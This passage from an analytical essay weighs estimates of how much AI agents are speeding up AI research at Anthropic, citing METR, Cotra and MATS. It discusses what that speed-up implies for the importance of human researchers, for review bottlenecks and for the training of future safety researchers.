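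METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up. Tadepalli disputes this, arguing that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong reason to give them proportionally more computing power. Allowing for that reduces AI's share to less than half. The public can't easily settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

In Greenblatt's formula, AI alone would have to multiply research labour by 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5, to double progress. In a July note, METR (2026) also guessed that doubling overall progress would take about 3.5 times the researcher output.

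Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that research labour must rise about tenfold to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment. Models improve through both better methods and more training compute, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments contribute equally to finding better methods, so labour must rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. It must rise further because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about 12, though people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

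A tenfold speed-up adds more research capacity than hiring nine colleagues for every researcher, because ten people have to coordinate and rarely do ten times the work of one. Cotra compares the speed-up to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring, however many people it added.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents an open safety research problem, closing the performance gap between a weak model and a strong one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, according to Winsome Marketing's summary of a report by Anthropic. The agents designed the experiments, but people chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' methods didn't transfer well to full-scale models.

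### Whether automation makes people matter less

If AI agents can replace researchers, the number of people in the field will matter much less. Suppose 600 researchers work alongside agents that do the work of another 5,400 people. Hiring 600 more people would raise total labour by only 10% and, by Greenblatt's formula, research output by about 5%. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000.

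If AI instead makes each researcher more productive, headcount matters as much as before. Doubling the number of researchers would still produce 46% more research, even if each did ten times as much as in 2024. The main disagreement is therefore about whether some of the work will still require people.

At Anthropic, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up part of a process helps less and less as the rest takes up more of the time. In a ten-day project with two days spent judging the results, agents that did the other eight days' work ten times faster would cut the total to 2.8 days. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't cut it below two. Adding people who can judge results would then help more than making the agents faster.

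The employers whom MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected experienced judgement to become scarcer for similar reasons. They found that junior engineers often accept badly designed AI-written code that senior engineers would notice, creating problems to fix later. They expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations also expected people who can invent new lines of research to become more valuable within two years. These are forecasts, and MATS told a commenter that it hadn't formally checked how well its 2024 report on hiring needs had held up.

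The evidence fits the employers' view better than the view that headcount hardly matters. But agents may soon be able to judge results too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year.

Automation could relieve or worsen the shortage of supervisors. If AI tutors and coding tools cut a beginner's training from 12 months to 9, the 105 supervisors in the worked example could train 280 new people a year, up from 210. If the supervisors instead had to spend half their training time checking agents, they could train only 105. That would also leave the field with fewer supervisors later, because they will mostly come from today's beginners.

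AI may also help some safety researchers much more than others. Lab staff can use unreleased models and far more computing power than most outsiders can afford. A nonprofit could therefore fall behind a lab's safety team of the same size, unless labs share their models or donors pay for much more computing power.

Capabilities research could also benefit more from agents than safety research. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which agents can attempt thousands of times and score automatically. Safety researchers more often have to work out what to measure before agents can do much of the work.
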